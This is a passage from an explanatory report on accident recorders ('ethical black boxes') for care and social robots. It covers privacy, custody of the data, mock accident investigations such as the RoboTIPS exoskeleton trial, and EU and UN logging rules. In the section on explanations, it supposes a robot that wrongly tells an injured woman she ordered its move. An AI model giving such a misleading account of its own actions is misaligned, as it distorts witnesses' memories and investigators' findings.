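The privacy objection is harder to answer. A care robot with two cameras and four microphones, like Pepper, might stay in a woman's bedroom at night in case she falls on the way to the bathroom. A recorder would store images that the robot could otherwise discard as soon as it had processed them, including images of her undressing. With the draft's suggested settings, it would save a picture every 10 seconds and keep each one for days. A defender of the recorder can reply that it adds no new sensors, since the robot may need to watch and listen to do its job, but this doesn't address the storage of the images.

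She may have agreed to this when the robot arrived, but if her memory is failing, she may have forgotten. Blake (2020), in the *Temple Law Review*, warns that care robots are meant to win patients' trust and affection, yet can record more than any human could. People are also less guarded around machines that look like humans or animals, according to Brookings' *When robots are everywhere what happens to the data they collect*. One signature on the day of delivery is therefore poor consent. Schafer and Edwards (2017), in *I Spy, with my Little Sensor*, call for "transparency by design" in robots. In the bedroom, this could mean a light that stays on while the recorder is storing images and a cover she can slide over the lens.

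The robot may also record other people who come into the room. A nurse who washes the patient hasn't signed anything agreeing to this and can't easily do the job elsewhere. Her employer might want to use the recordings to check how fast she works, which has nothing to do with robot accidents. Rules on access to the recordings have to protect her as well as the patient.

The data that would best explain a robot's failure are often the most private. Storing only the robot's conclusions, such as "person in bed" or "person on floor", would reduce the intrusion. But if the robot mistook a woman on the floor for a pile of blankets, the log would repeat the mistake and leave out the picture that could expose it. Without the images, no one could replay a controller that relies on them.

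A reasonable compromise would be to delete images after a day or two unless there has been an accident, and to keep records of movements and decisions for months, subject to whatever the law requires. Movement data are less revealing than images, though they can still show how often a person gets up at night. But if a harm became apparent only after several weeks, the images would already have been deleted.

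The draft standard has no rules on consent, encryption or access, although *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* had listed the privacy of recorded data as an open problem five years earlier. Winfield and colleagues present debugging and improving the robot as a benefit of the recorder. Developers could use the same bedroom pictures to train their next model, even though people had accepted the recorder for accident investigation. In the survey by Pattinson and colleagues, 74% opposed commercial uses of vehicle data such as advertising, and people might well feel more strongly about data from a bedroom.

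Access to the recordings need not be the same for everyone. *IEEE P7001* describes a draft standard that sets separate levels of transparency for users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. The nurse needs to know that the robot records, while an investigator may need to see the pictures, but only those from around the time of the accident.

### Who should hold the data

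Deciding who should keep the log is difficult because everyone close to the accident has something to lose. The log might show that the manufacturer shipped a faulty detector, that the care home ignored a warning or that the user gave a bad command. Nobody with a stake in the result should be able to alter the log or withhold it alone. In 2018, Winfield and Jack Stilgoe applied similar reasoning in the *Guardian*, arguing that self-driving car companies should not investigate their own crashes.

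Handing all the data to an independent body would remove that conflict of interest but create a new danger, because one break-in could expose recordings from thousands of bedrooms. Leaving the encrypted log in the robot and giving the independent body only the key would be safer, since neither the body nor the owner could read the log alone. A chain of hashes could expose tampering, but someone would still need the legal power to demand the robot from an owner who refused. Disputes over withheld crash data show that this is a practical worry.

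The user should normally be able to see her own data. She shouldn't have a veto, though, because the injured person might be a visitor.

### "Why did you just do that?"

A robot that explains itself could help its user before any accident happens. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* proposes a "Why did you do that?" button for robots that assist people at home. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues, in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, also want users to be able to ask "what would you do if…?"

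According to the draft standard, a controller that reads the log to answer questions breaks the rule that the recorder must stay passive. A separate program with no connection to the motors could speak the answers from a copy of the log.

A robot's explanation of an accident could also change what a witness remembers. Suppose the robot bumps into a woman and wrongly tells her that she had ordered it to move. A week later, she may sincerely remember giving the order. The recorder should therefore store every explanation the robot gives, so that investigators can compare it with the original data. Webb and colleagues accept that a robot's account of its own actions is not neutral and that investigators should weigh it against other evidence. Investigators would need particular care with a robot that has a learned controller, because a fluent answer may be only a guess.

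### How far the comparison with aviation goes

Larger aircraft got flight recorders in 1958, 43 years after the first national agency for investigating air accidents was founded. Social robots would get recorders first, because no agency specialises in their accidents. Webb and colleagues do not assume that everything in aviation will transfer to robots, and they stress that the recorder improves safety only as part of an investigation.

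Aviation also has a few large manufacturers and strong regulators that can ground a fleet. Care robots may come from many small companies, and if one closes, there may be nobody left to explain its decision codes. A rugged recorder hardly affects the price of an airliner but would noticeably raise the price of a cheap robot. A software recorder and a memory card, however, would cost little.

The difference in training strengthens the case for recorders, because investigators depend more on the log when witnesses can't explain what the machine did. A surviving pilot can usually give an expert account of what the aircraft did, but the woman in the care-robot story remembers nothing after her fall, and her neighbour didn't notice the robot.

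However, nobody will spend a year investigating a bruised leg. A better model may be the smaller inquiries that airlines run themselves. There are hundreds or thousands of these each year, and most take days or weeks. A standard log format would help such inquiries a great deal, because an investigator with two days can't spend one of them working out what the fields mean.

Cars may be a closer comparison than aircraft, since they are cheaper, far more numerous and operated by ordinary people. Pattinson and colleagues point out that the recorders international rules prescribe for cars store no sound or video. A care robot with such a recorder would be much easier to accept in a bedroom, but the log might not show why the robot missed a fall.

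Leaving out the recorder is therefore not always irresponsible. It is irresponsible for a robot that looks after a frail person living alone, because a failure could be fatal and there may be no witness. But fitting the recorder meets only part of a company's responsibility. The company also needs a plan for who will read the recordings and who must not.

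## How investigators would use the record, and what mock accidents have shown

A robot's log is of little use in explaining an accident until investigators compare it with the scene and with what witnesses remember. Airlines, railways and hospitals have long-established ways of doing this, and in 2020 Winfield and colleagues adapted them for robots. Their work is part of RoboTIPS, a five-year project with British public funding that began in March 2019. Its researchers have since staged accidents with real robots and asked investigators to explain them.

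### Three questions and a test for causes

Safety investigators ask what happened, why it happened and what should change to prevent it from happening again. The first question is about facts, such as where the robot was when somebody fell. To answer the second, investigators look at much more than the machine. They often use the "Swiss cheese" model, which treats safety as layers of protection, such as alarms, training, management decisions and regulation. Every layer has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The third question leads to recommendations, which are the purpose of the investigation.

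To find an accident's causes, Winfield and colleagues propose why-because analysis, a method that Peter Ladkin and others developed for complex systems of people and machines. Investigators first gather all the evidence and identify the facts, preferably backing up witness statements with physical evidence. They then list which facts led to which outcomes and agree on what the accident was and whether there was more than one. Finally, they draw a graph from the accident downwards, linking each event to its causes. The graph can include "unevents", things that should have happened but didn't, such as an alarm that never sounded.

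Each link in the graph has to pass a counterfactual test, under which one event is a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. If a woman falls off a chair, climbing onto it was a cause, because she could not have fallen from it otherwise. Investigators can check the graph one link at a time and, if necessary, formally prove that it is correct.

Investigators find it hard to establish what would have happened if something had been different. This is easier with robots, because investigators who have a good enough log can sometimes rerun the controller with that change and see the result.

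### Two accidents in one flat

In the full version of the care-robot case, the woman, Rose, lives in a retirement complex. Sensors around her flat track her movements and send data to the robot through a central hub. The investigators photograph the flat, interview the witnesses and get a report from her doctor, who says she has been forgetting things more often. Rose remembers climbing on a chair to reach a high kitchen cupboard, then slipping. She had not put on her fall-alarm bracelet that day. Her condition when the paramedics arrived suggests she was too weak for the robot to hear her from more than two metres away.

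The recorder supplies the previous 24 hours of data. The log shows the lost connection and the faulty camera data but has no entry for Rose's fall. It also shows that the robot asked aloud for help with its connection several times. The robot had detected its own fault, but only Rose was there to hear it, and she probably did not understand the problem.

The investigators decide that there were two accidents. The first was the fall, which they conclude the robot did not cause. The second was the robot's failure to raise the alarm, and here four separate routes had failed:

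| Route to an alarm | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| The robot hears Rose calling | It was too far away, probably because without the hub it did not know where she was |
| The robot's own sensors detect the fall | Disinfectant had almost certainly damaged them |
| The flat's sensors report the fall | Their data could not reach the robot without the hub |
| Rose's bracelet sends a signal | She was not wearing it, and its signal also goes through the hub |

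The robot also needed the hub to send an alarm, so without the connection it could neither detect the fall nor alert anyone.

If the cleaner had never wiped the robot with disinfectant, the robot's sensors might have detected the fall, but it still could not have called for help. On a strict reading of the test of causes, the damaged sensors were therefore not a cause of the missing alarm that afternoon. The lost connection was a cause, because with a working hub the flat's sensors would probably have reported the fall and the robot could have passed the message on. This matters to the cleaner, who would otherwise be easy to blame.

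Winfield and colleagues still include the damaged sensors in their graph, and they are right to if the aim is prevention. The next time Rose falls, the hub may work and the robot's own sensors may fail. Investigators using the Swiss cheese model look for every safeguard with a weakness, including those the strict test leaves out because they made no difference on the day.

The team makes six recommendations, in order of priority:

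1. Give the robot a backup connection, for instance through the mobile phone network.
2. Have it report a lost WiFi connection to a maintenance engineer instead of to Rose.
3. Let the hub make an emergency call by landline, so that the bracelet does not depend on the robot.
4. Make the robot's microphones more sensitive.
5. Have the robot remind Rose every day to put on her bracelet.
6. Advise the cleaner not to use disinfectant on the robot.

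The first of these, a backup connection, would probably not have been enough by itself, because the robot could have called for help but still would not have detected that Rose had fallen. Similarly, a hub that can phone for help when someone triggers the bracelet cannot help a woman who has forgotten to wear it. The second of these makes the first much more useful, because the connection had been failing on and off for a day and an engineer might have repaired it in time.

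The last recommendation is the weakest. The complex ordered the disinfecting to control infection, so the recommendation should be addressed to the complex and include another way to keep the robot clean.

The finding that the robot did not cause the fall is less secure than it looks, because it depends on Rose's memory of slipping. In the 2019 version of the story she also had bruises on her legs, which the 2020 version leaves out. If the bruises had been kept, the investigators would have had to work out where Rose and the robot were when she fell. The log is supposed to include both positions, but with the hub disconnected and the robot's sensors damaged, those records might have been wrong or missing.

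### What a neighbour remembers

A real investigation would depend partly on the person who found Rose. Webb, Dumitru and colleagues (2021), in *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, tested how much such a witness might recall. In November 2020 they interviewed 22 people individually by video call. Each played Rose's neighbour, a 70-year-old who had arranged to go to bingo with her. A researcher narrated the story, showed drawings of the scene and asked what the participant wanted to do at each point.

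Everyone got into the flat and found Rose on the floor with her robot nearby. At some point they all heard the robot say "Can you help? Cannot connect to Internet." After the ambulance left, the researcher asked them to tell the manager of the complex everything they had done and seen. Although no more than about half an hour had passed, several did not mention that the robot had spoken or moved closer to them, even when the researcher asked about the robot directly. The robot's sentence was the best clue to why it had raised no alarm.

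This is a good reason for a recorder to store everything a robot says. But the study can't show how much a log would have helped, because there was no recorder data and nobody tried to solve the case.

The participants may also have left out details because the details seemed too ordinary to mention, or because the participants were at home and only half paying attention. Sixteen of the 22 were 35 or younger, and one early response to finding Rose was a joke about looking for someone else to take to bingo. Someone who found a real friend on the floor would be far more upset.

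On the other hand, the participants knew that the study was about robots, which affected what they did. Only two said they would check whether Rose's door was unlocked, while several went back to fetch their own robot first. A real neighbour would probably pay less attention to the robot than they did and might remember even less about it.

### Trials with Pepper and a robot dog

The project had planned its first staged accident before the pandemic. Under the 2020 plan by Winkle and colleagues, an actor would play the user, someone with no background in robotics would play the neighbour, and a real health worker would play the paramedic. The investigators, none of them project researchers, would have a day to solve the case.

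The pilot in April 2022 was more modest. Five colleagues from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory played the parts, and Rose became Ross because they were all men. A Pepper robot wandered around the flat. The two colleagues from Oxford who investigated had no prior knowledge of the accident, but they were not really outsiders. One of them, Keri Grieman, had written about the project two weeks earlier in The Next Web's *How to investigate when a robot causes an accident* (2022), which describes the ethical black box as something "we have created".

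On his personal blog, Winfield wrote that the pair correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident from the log and the "not always reliable" testimony. He withheld the details because he wanted to reuse the scenario.

He and his colleagues did so in July 2022, with five new volunteers and investigators who were experts in accident investigation and robot safety. RoboTIPS reports that these investigators also reached the correct answer, and it promised a full report in an open-access journal. None of the titles in RoboTIPS's *publications and useful links* is clearly that report, although a 2023 paper on the list includes a case study from social care. Without a detailed account, it is hard to tell how much the investigators learned from the log and how much from asking people.

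The next trial, at Oxford in June 2023, involved a fictional case of psychological harm. A young girl becomes so attached to a robot dog that the relationship is addictive and stressful, partly because a software virus has changed how the dog behaves. For ethical and practical reasons, the team staged only the investigation. According to RoboTIPS, the investigators used the log and the testimony to find out why the dog was misbehaving. A log can plausibly show when a toy's behaviour changed, but to learn how the girl felt, the investigators would have had to ask people who knew her.

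### The exoskeleton test

The Responsible Technology Institute's *Successful accident investigation for RoboTIPS project* dates the best-documented trial, held at the Bristol laboratory, to 21 February 2024. The trial used a Tribonix exoskeleton, a powered suit for the arms that weighs 6.2 kg. Sensors measure electrical activity in the wearer's biceps and triceps, and motors help bend and straighten the elbows.

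In the scenario by Winfield and colleagues, a warehouse worker called Paul wears the suit to lift boxes onto high shelves while his colleague Mike supervises. They argue and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike says that Paul used the strength of the suit to push him, which Paul denies. Paul's manager advises him to take a break, but he goes back to work without waiting for another supervisor. A box then falls on his face, and a colleague finds him unconscious. The paramedic cannot move Paul's arm because the suit has gone stiff. Paul later says that the suit stopped responding and kept him from protecting his face, but the manager suspects that he was upset and made a wrong movement.

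The organisers told the whole plot only to the volunteer who played Paul, so that he would not be frightened or hurt. The others knew their own roles and improvised. The team staged the second accident by disconnecting the suit's power while Paul was not moving a box.

Two investigators arrived afterwards, knowing only what type of robot was involved. They inspected the scene and the suit, interviewed all six characters, including the manufacturer's representative, and then read the log. All of this happened in one day, whereas a real investigation would take weeks or months and need a larger team.

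The recorder logged 12 values once a second: four muscle-sensor readings, a decision signal for each elbow motor, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. The suit sent them by Bluetooth to a laptop, which stored them. A fault on the day prevented the recorder from capturing the muscle-sensor data.

The investigators could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike or Mike had tripped. The log showed no arm movement by the suit during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed him, but they had low confidence in this without the muscle data. Even complete data might not have settled the question, because the recorder measured movement only at the elbows, and a shove with straight arms might not have appeared in the position readings. A quick shove could also have happened between two readings. The published scenario gives only the two men's conflicting stories,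 so the investigators' conclusions cannot be checked against a correct answer.

They did much better with Paul's fall. Every value in the log went to zero when he fell, and they correctly concluded, with high confidence, that the suit had lost all power. They also blamed Paul's decision to work without a supervisor.

They made four recommendations:

- Co-workers should always keep a minimum safe distance from anyone wearing the suit.
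- A manager's instruction to stop work or wait for a supervisor should be mandatory.
- The suit should have a fail-safe, so that it cannot freeze under load when the power fails.
- An alarm should tell the wearer if the muscle sensors have failed.

The fail-safe is the most useful of these, because it would protect a wearer who had done nothing wrong. The alarm was a response to the real fault, which was not in the script, but it may target the wrong part. The suit was otherwise working normally, so the sensors may have been fine and only the recording failed.

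An apparent earlier draft by Winfield and colleagues lists only the first three recommendations and describes the investigators' confidence about the scuffle as "reasonable" rather than low. Low confidence fits the evidence better, but the change suggests that nobody had agreed on a confidence scale beforehand.

### Zeros in the log

Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power loss, but later in the same paper they report that all-zero records could mean either a robot failure or a recorder fault. A motor doesn't cool to zero in a second, so the zeros show that the measurements stopped, but not why. A recorder fault was plausible because the recording had already gone wrong once that day, and a dropped Bluetooth connection might have produced the same zeros.

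High confidence was still reasonable because Paul's account and the stiff arm both pointed to the suit, but that confidence came from the witnesses as well as the log.

The investigators' remedy was the regular "heartbeat" entry. If the readings fall to zero but the heartbeat continues, the sensors or their wiring are probably at fault. If the heartbeat stops too, the robot may have lost power or the link to the recorder may have failed. A second heartbeat from a recorder with its own battery would at least show that the recorder was still running. Logging the supply voltage would also help. It was not among the 12 values logged, although the project's draft standard has a field for the battery level.

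The investigators also found the muscle and control data hard to interpret, perhaps partly because so much was missing. The log held 12 values for each second, so even ten minutes of it contained 7,200 numbers. They wanted software that could plot trends or animate the suit's movements, and they wished they had an exoskeleton expert on the team.

In hindsight, the investigators thought they should have read the log before the interviews, so that they could ask more pointed questions. But they also saw a risk in reading it first, because a log is persuasive but records only part of what happened. An investigator who has already seen the zeros in the log may stop listening when the manager talks about Paul's mood.

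A sensible compromise would be for investigators to hear each witness's free account first, then read the log and return with specific questions. The first interview should come early, because the neighbours in the role-play study left out so much even soon after the event.

### A fairer test

No team tried to solve the case without the log, so the test can't establish Winfield and colleagues' conclusion that the recorder played a "critical role" in the investigation. A team without the log could still have inspected the suit and used Paul's account and the paramedic's description of the frozen arm, and it might well have suspected a power failure.

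The investigators were not fully independent either. Carl Macrae, who led them, is an expert on accident investigation and did not know the plot. But he had co-written both the 2020 framework being tested and the plan that excluded project researchers from the investigation. The man who played the manufacturer's expert and a co-founder of Tribonix both co-wrote the paper on the test.

The mock accidents were also fairly easy tests of a recorder. Pepper followed a preset routine and the suit lost power, so neither trial tested whether investigators can use a log to explain a bad decision by a learned controller.

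A better experiment would not be very expensive. The organisers could film a staged accident and the witness interviews, then give the same material to many teams but the log to only half of them. All the teams should investigate the same run because, as Webb and colleagues pointed out in 2019, two runs of an identical scenario would produce different data. The organisers would know the true cause, so they could mark each team's answer. If the log raised the share of correct answers from 50% to 90%, an experiment with about 20 teams in each group would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiment should be repeated with other accidents, including some in which the robot did nothing wrong, to find out whether a log full of odd readings leads investigators to blame it anyway.

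### Who should be on the team

For real accidents, Winfield and colleagues propose a team of five:

- an independent lead investigator with experience of accidents
- an independent expert on how people and robots interact
- an independent expert on robot hardware and software
- a senior manager from the place where the accident happened
- a senior engineer from the robot's manufacturer

They would add other specialists where necessary, such as a child psychologist for an accident with a toy.

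The investigators in the exoskeleton test had no technical expert and felt they needed one, which supports including one on the team. The last two members, the manager and the engineer, would have conflicts of interest. In Rose's case, the manager would come from the complex that ordered the disinfecting, and the engineer from the company whose robot could not call for help without the hub. The team needs their knowledge, and the engineer may be the only person who can decode the log, but neither should have a say in the findings. It would be better to interview them as witnesses, as the exoskeleton investigators did with the manufacturer's representative.

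### Whom to call

In 2020, Winfield and colleagues found no equivalent of Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch for investigating real accidents with social robots. Who would investigate depended on where the accident happened. If a self-driving car crashed in Britain, the police would attend but would struggle to explain a software failure. The US National Transportation Safety Board was the only investigation body the researchers knew of with experience of such crashes, and it had handled five.

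An accident in an English care home could go to the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care, or to the Health and Safety Executive, because a care home is also a workplace. Winfield and colleagues doubted that either had the expertise to investigate a robot. For accidents that no such body covers, the only option was to contact the manufacturer. A family whose mother fell in her own house would therefore depend on the company's goodwill, as at the start of the care-robot case.

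They wanted regulators to set up their own branches for robot accidents and, more urgently, to start recording every accident and near miss. Separate branches seem excessive while serious accidents are rare, because each would see very few cases. One group of specialists that any regulator could call in would gain experience faster.

Hospitals and care providers could investigate the smaller incidents themselves, but they would need somebody who can read a robot's log. Staff in the English National Health Service already report more than 2 million safety incidents a year, about 50,000 of which cause moderate or severe harm or death, and hospitals routinely run their own investigations.

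Winfield and colleagues also ask for a clear label on every robot with its make, model and manufacturer's contact details. The label would cost almost nothing. Without it, a neighbour who finds someone on the floor may not be able to identify the robot, which would make it harder to report.

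## Recorder requirements in laws and standards

From 20 January 2027, EU law will require some robots to keep logs of their software and safety decisions. In June 2026, the UN approved rules that require a much fuller record, but only from self-driving vehicles. Neither set of rules requires the ethical black box described in the 2022 draft standard, and both may exclude a robot that lives with a frail person.

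### Logs under the EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, sets the health and safety requirements that machines must meet before companies can sell them in the EU. It replaces a directive from 2006 and takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). "Machinery" means, roughly, any powered assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, so nearly all robots meet the definition. The regulation's exceptions include cars, military machines and some household appliances.

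A machine under the regulation must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely. It must also collect evidence whenever somebody changes its software or settings, with or without permission. The control system must log these changes and every version of the safety software uploaded after the sale, and keep the log for five years after the upload. Such a log would supply the software version, which the 2022 draft standard has no field for.

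The regulation also requires machines to record data on how their software-based safety systems reach decisions, but only if the machines have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and can operate with varying levels of autonomy. The data must remain available for a year. Under the draft standard, by contrast, a recorder that stores images might overwrite its decision codes within a week.

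The regulation does not define "self-evolving", which leaves the scope of the recording duty unclear. A robot that keeps learning in its owner's home clearly qualifies. But many learned controllers stop learning before the sale and stay the same until the next update, so a manufacturer could argue that its robot does not evolve. The regulation also refers to a machine's "learning phase", which suggests that lawmakers had machine learning in mind but does not settle whether these robots are covered. If the manufacturer's argument succeeded, the duty to record decisions would not apply to the robots whose decisions are hardest to explain.

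The decision log is also limited to safety functions, meaning functions that protect people by removing or reducing a risk. Collision avoidance is an obvious example, but a fall detector is less clearly one because it protects the user from a danger the robot did not create. The company behind Rose's robot might therefore have had no legal duty to record why the robot raised no alarm.

Even where the duty applies, the regulation sets no format or recording rate. One company could log every sensor reading behind a decision to stop while another logs only the word "stop", and both might claim to have recorded data on the decision.

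### A log for the authorities

Both logs exist "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine with the regulation's safety requirements when a national authority makes a reasoned request. An authority could make such a request after an accident. Its inquiry might resemble an accident investigation, but it would check whether the robot met those requirements, and a robot that meets them can still hurt someone.

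The regulation does not give an injured user, her insurer or an independent investigator access to the data. It is less clear whether the word "exclusively" stops a manufacturer from using it to fix a fault. Such a ban would be strange in a safety law, and a manufacturer could probably avoid it by keeping a second log for its engineers.

The restriction also fits badly with another part of the regulation. When the European Commission decides which types of machine need stricter assessment, it must consider known accidents and serious "close calls", and member states must send it this information every five years. The logs would be a good source of information on close calls, since they could show how often a robot's safety system stopped it just in time, but on a strict reading of the restriction, nobody may use them for this.

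Other provisions come closer to what Winfield and colleagues wanted. A machine's instructions must give the manufacturer's name and full address and explain what to do after an accident or breakdown. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also tell its operators what it is going to do and why. It doesn't have to store these explanations, so an investigator might never learn what a robot told its operator before an accident.

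### The AI Act and the 2026 Omnibus

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has stronger duties for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. As adopted, it required these systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and providers to keep any logs under their control for at least six months. Providers also had to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if somebody had died. These duties would suit robots well, because the company would have to report an injury without waiting for a request.

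The AI Act's requirements on logs and serious incidents no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the Machinery Regulation to a list of laws for which only a few articles of the AI Act apply. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's articles on logs and serious incidents. These must apply by 2 August 2028.

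That is also the new date for high-risk AI in other products. The AI Act still applies directly to robot toys and robots that count as medical devices, but its high-risk rules cover them only if the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The date is earlier, 2 December 2027, for high-risk systems that the Act lists by use, such as some biometric systems.

The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component, which helps to determine whether a robot's software is high-risk. The definition covers software whose failure would endanger somebody's health, but not software that a company uses solely for convenience or for aspects of user assistance unrelated to safety. A robot arm's controller should therefore count if the arm could knock a person over, even if the manufacturer describes the controller as user assistance.

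Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* (2026) calls the removal of machinery from the Act's direct scope "so concerning" because workers can die when safety software fails. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks, says the aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than eliminate them, but that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. Social Europe's worry is justified for the period before August 2028, when machines may have no equivalent of the Act's incident reports. After that, the Commission has limited freedom, since it could hardly claim to reflect an article on serious incidents without requiring anyone to report them. It could still define the duty so narrowly that it covered few robot accidents.

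### A home-help robot in December 2027

Suppose a company sells a home-help robot to an 82-year-old woman in Lyon in September 2027. The robot has cameras, WiFi and a learned controller, and in October the company updates its collision-avoidance software. In December the robot drives into her as she leaves the bathroom, and she breaks her hip.

Whether the robot must keep a log depends first on what kind of product it is. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, and a robot with WiFi is radio equipment. So the company could call the robot a household appliance and argue that no log is required. Compliance Gate's *List of Products covered by the Machinery Regulation*, a guide for businesses, lists service robots as machinery, which seems the better reading for a machine that moves around a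 frail person. But the exception doesn't mention home robots, so an authority or a court might have to decide.

If the robot is machinery, the regulation would leave an investigator with these records:

| Question | Record that the regulation requires |
|---|---|
| Which safety software was running? | The October update, in a log kept until October 2032 |
| Had anyone changed the software or settings? | Evidence of the intervention |
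| Why didn't the robot stop? | Data on its safety decisions, kept until December 2028, if the robot counts as self-evolving |
| What did its cameras see? | None specified |
| What had she told it to do? | None specified |
| How fast was it moving? | None specified |

A careful company might store the camera images and the speed as part of its data on safety decisions, but a company that feared a lawsuit might leave them out, and the vague wording would make that easier to defend. Without the images, nobody could rerun the controller to find out whether it had classified her as part of the door frame.

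A French authority could request both logs if it gave its reasons, but the Machinery Regulation gives the woman and her children no such right. She could ask for a copy of her personal data under EU data protection law, though the company might dispute that a decision code is personal data. If she sued, a court might order the company to disclose the logs, depending on the rules of evidence. Her family would be better off than the one in the original care-robot case because some record would probably exist, but they would still need somebody else to obtain it.

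The AI Act would not help them in December 2027. Before the Omnibus, all the Act's rules were due to apply by August 2027. If the robot had counted as high-risk, the company would have had to keep event logs and report the broken hip. Now the company's equivalent duties under the Machinery Regulation may not start until August 2028. General product-safety law may still require the company to report the accident, but that wouldn't produce a record of what the robot sensed.

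The family could be even worse off if the company successfully argued that the robot was an appliance. The robot would then come under the rules for radio equipment, and the AI Act's high-risk duties would apply to it, from August 2028, only if an outside body had to assess it for health and safety reasons. An assessment of radio interference alone doesn't count. A home robot could therefore be exempt from both sets of logging duties even after 2028. The simplest remedy would be for the EU to state that a mobile home robot is machinery, even if it also does housework.

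### Recorders in self-driving vehicles

The rules for vehicles are much more detailed. They come from a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) that also includes Japan, the United States and other countries outside Europe. They distinguish two recorders. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *RoAD*, which outlines a Jirotka-led project on vehicle data, describes both in their earlier, draft form.

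An event data recorder stores information about a vehicle's behaviour and the severity of a crash when an event such as an airbag going off triggers it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) sets the rules for approving vehicles with these recorders, and a later regulation covers heavy vehicles. A data storage system for automated driving is always on and records interactions between the driver and the automated system. After a crash, its records can help establish whether the person or the software was driving.

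The Oxford Robotics Institute warned that even together, the two recorders might not hold the data an investigation needs, especially after a collision or near miss with a pedestrian or cyclist. For example, a car can hit a pedestrian without setting off its airbags. Drivers and their lawyers might also struggle to get the data.

The newest rules address part of this problem. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that UNECE adopted a global technical regulation on automated driving and a matching UN regulation on 24 June 2026. Vehicles must have a data storage system, and manufacturers must monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Countries still have to apply the rules. Canada, for instance, is expected to update its vehicle standards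 over the next few years.

According to the *DSSAD guidance document* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the system should log the time of certain events, such as when the automated driving switches on or off, when the vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for, and when it falls back on an emergency response. Around a collision, it should also store continuous data on the vehicle's movements and sensors. The UN working group on recorders moved this guidance for manufacturers into an annex of the new regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*.

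Images were a late addition that the group agreed to make mandatory. A proposal to amend the draft regulation, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, specified pictures from 7 seconds before the triggering event to 7 seconds after it. Fourteen seconds of pictures would be far less intrusive than the ethical black box's default of one picture every 10 seconds all day, and more useful for explaining a crash. A care robot could use the same method for collisions, but not for a fall that it fails to notice.

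Access is also easier than under the Machinery Regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the data must be retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard, so an investigator should not need the manufacturer's own equipment. The vehicle's display must show when automated driving was switched on or off, although data protection rules may limit who sees the exact times. No comparable requirement would let the woman in Lyon read even a basic log on her robot's screen.

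Manufacturers and regulators still disagree about how much to record. For the next version of the event data recorder, due in March 2027, the working group chose 10 readings a second rather than two, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Industry had objected to the burden, while regulators wanted the higher rate to help them reconstruct accidents. The ethical black box draft sets a default of one record every two seconds, a twentieth of the rate the group chose. The group has not yet decided how to record near misses or exactly what counts as one.

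CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), which gives the view of European car-part suppliers, warns that storing non-essential data would raise cloud costs and complicate vehicle design. This objection has some merit for a fleet that sends data to the cloud all day, but much less for a few seconds of readings around a crash, which fit easily on a cheap memory card.

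The UN regulation covers passenger and goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A small delivery robot that travels on the pavement would normally fall outside these categories. In the EU it would probably count as machinery, so it might have to log only a safety decision if it knocked down a pedestrian, whereas a van would have to keep a detailed crash record.

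### Voluntary standards

Engineers have also written voluntary standards. IEEE (2023), an international engineering association, publishes IEEE 1616.1, which defines the data that self-driving vehicles should store. It also specifies a lock for the vehicle's diagnostic port to guard against data tampering.

IEEE 7001-2021 is closer to the ethical black box because it covers autonomous systems in general. It is the final version of the P7001 draft, which sets separate levels of transparency for each group, from users to accident investigators. A robot that explains itself in plain words but stores no data can therefore reach a high level for users and a low one for investigators. A care-home company could require in its contracts that every robot it buys meet a minimum level for investigators. Manufacturers can ignore the standard unless a contract or law refers to it.

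The ethical black box draft could gain legal weight through the Machinery Regulation, which requires data on safety decisions but does not specify a format. The draft could supply one. Under EU law, a product that follows an officially recognised "harmonised standard" is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. If European standards bodies corrected the draft's faults and adopted it as such a standard, manufacturers could still prove compliance in other ways, but most would probably follow the standard because it would be easier.

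### Britain's roundtable

RoboTIPS instead took the draft to British policymakers at a roundtable on 9 February, probably in 2023, with the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Data Analytics, an informal group of members of both Houses. According to the University of Oxford, Lord Holmes of Richmond chaired it, and the speakers were Jirotka, Winfield and Lord Clement-Jones, who co-chaired a similar group on AI. The organisers had published the draft to get suggestions for improving it. Such groups cannot make law, and the ethical black box remains voluntary in Britain.

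British officials have had more influence on recorders for vehicles. In *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, Chen and Hynd (2025) describe how the government took part in the UN working group that specified the data for automated driving. Their technical advice concerned the data needed to monitor safety and investigate incidents, which is much the same purpose as the ethical black box has.

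According to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (2026), the EU's Machinery Regulation and its amendments apply in Northern Ireland under the Windsor Framework, the region's post-Brexit trade arrangement with the EU. The regulation's logging rules will therefore cover a robot sold to a care home in Belfast but not one sold in Bristol. Few manufacturers would want to build two versions, so the Bristol robot may well have the same logs, but British authorities could not use the EU regulation to ask for them.

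## Whether recorders change what developers do

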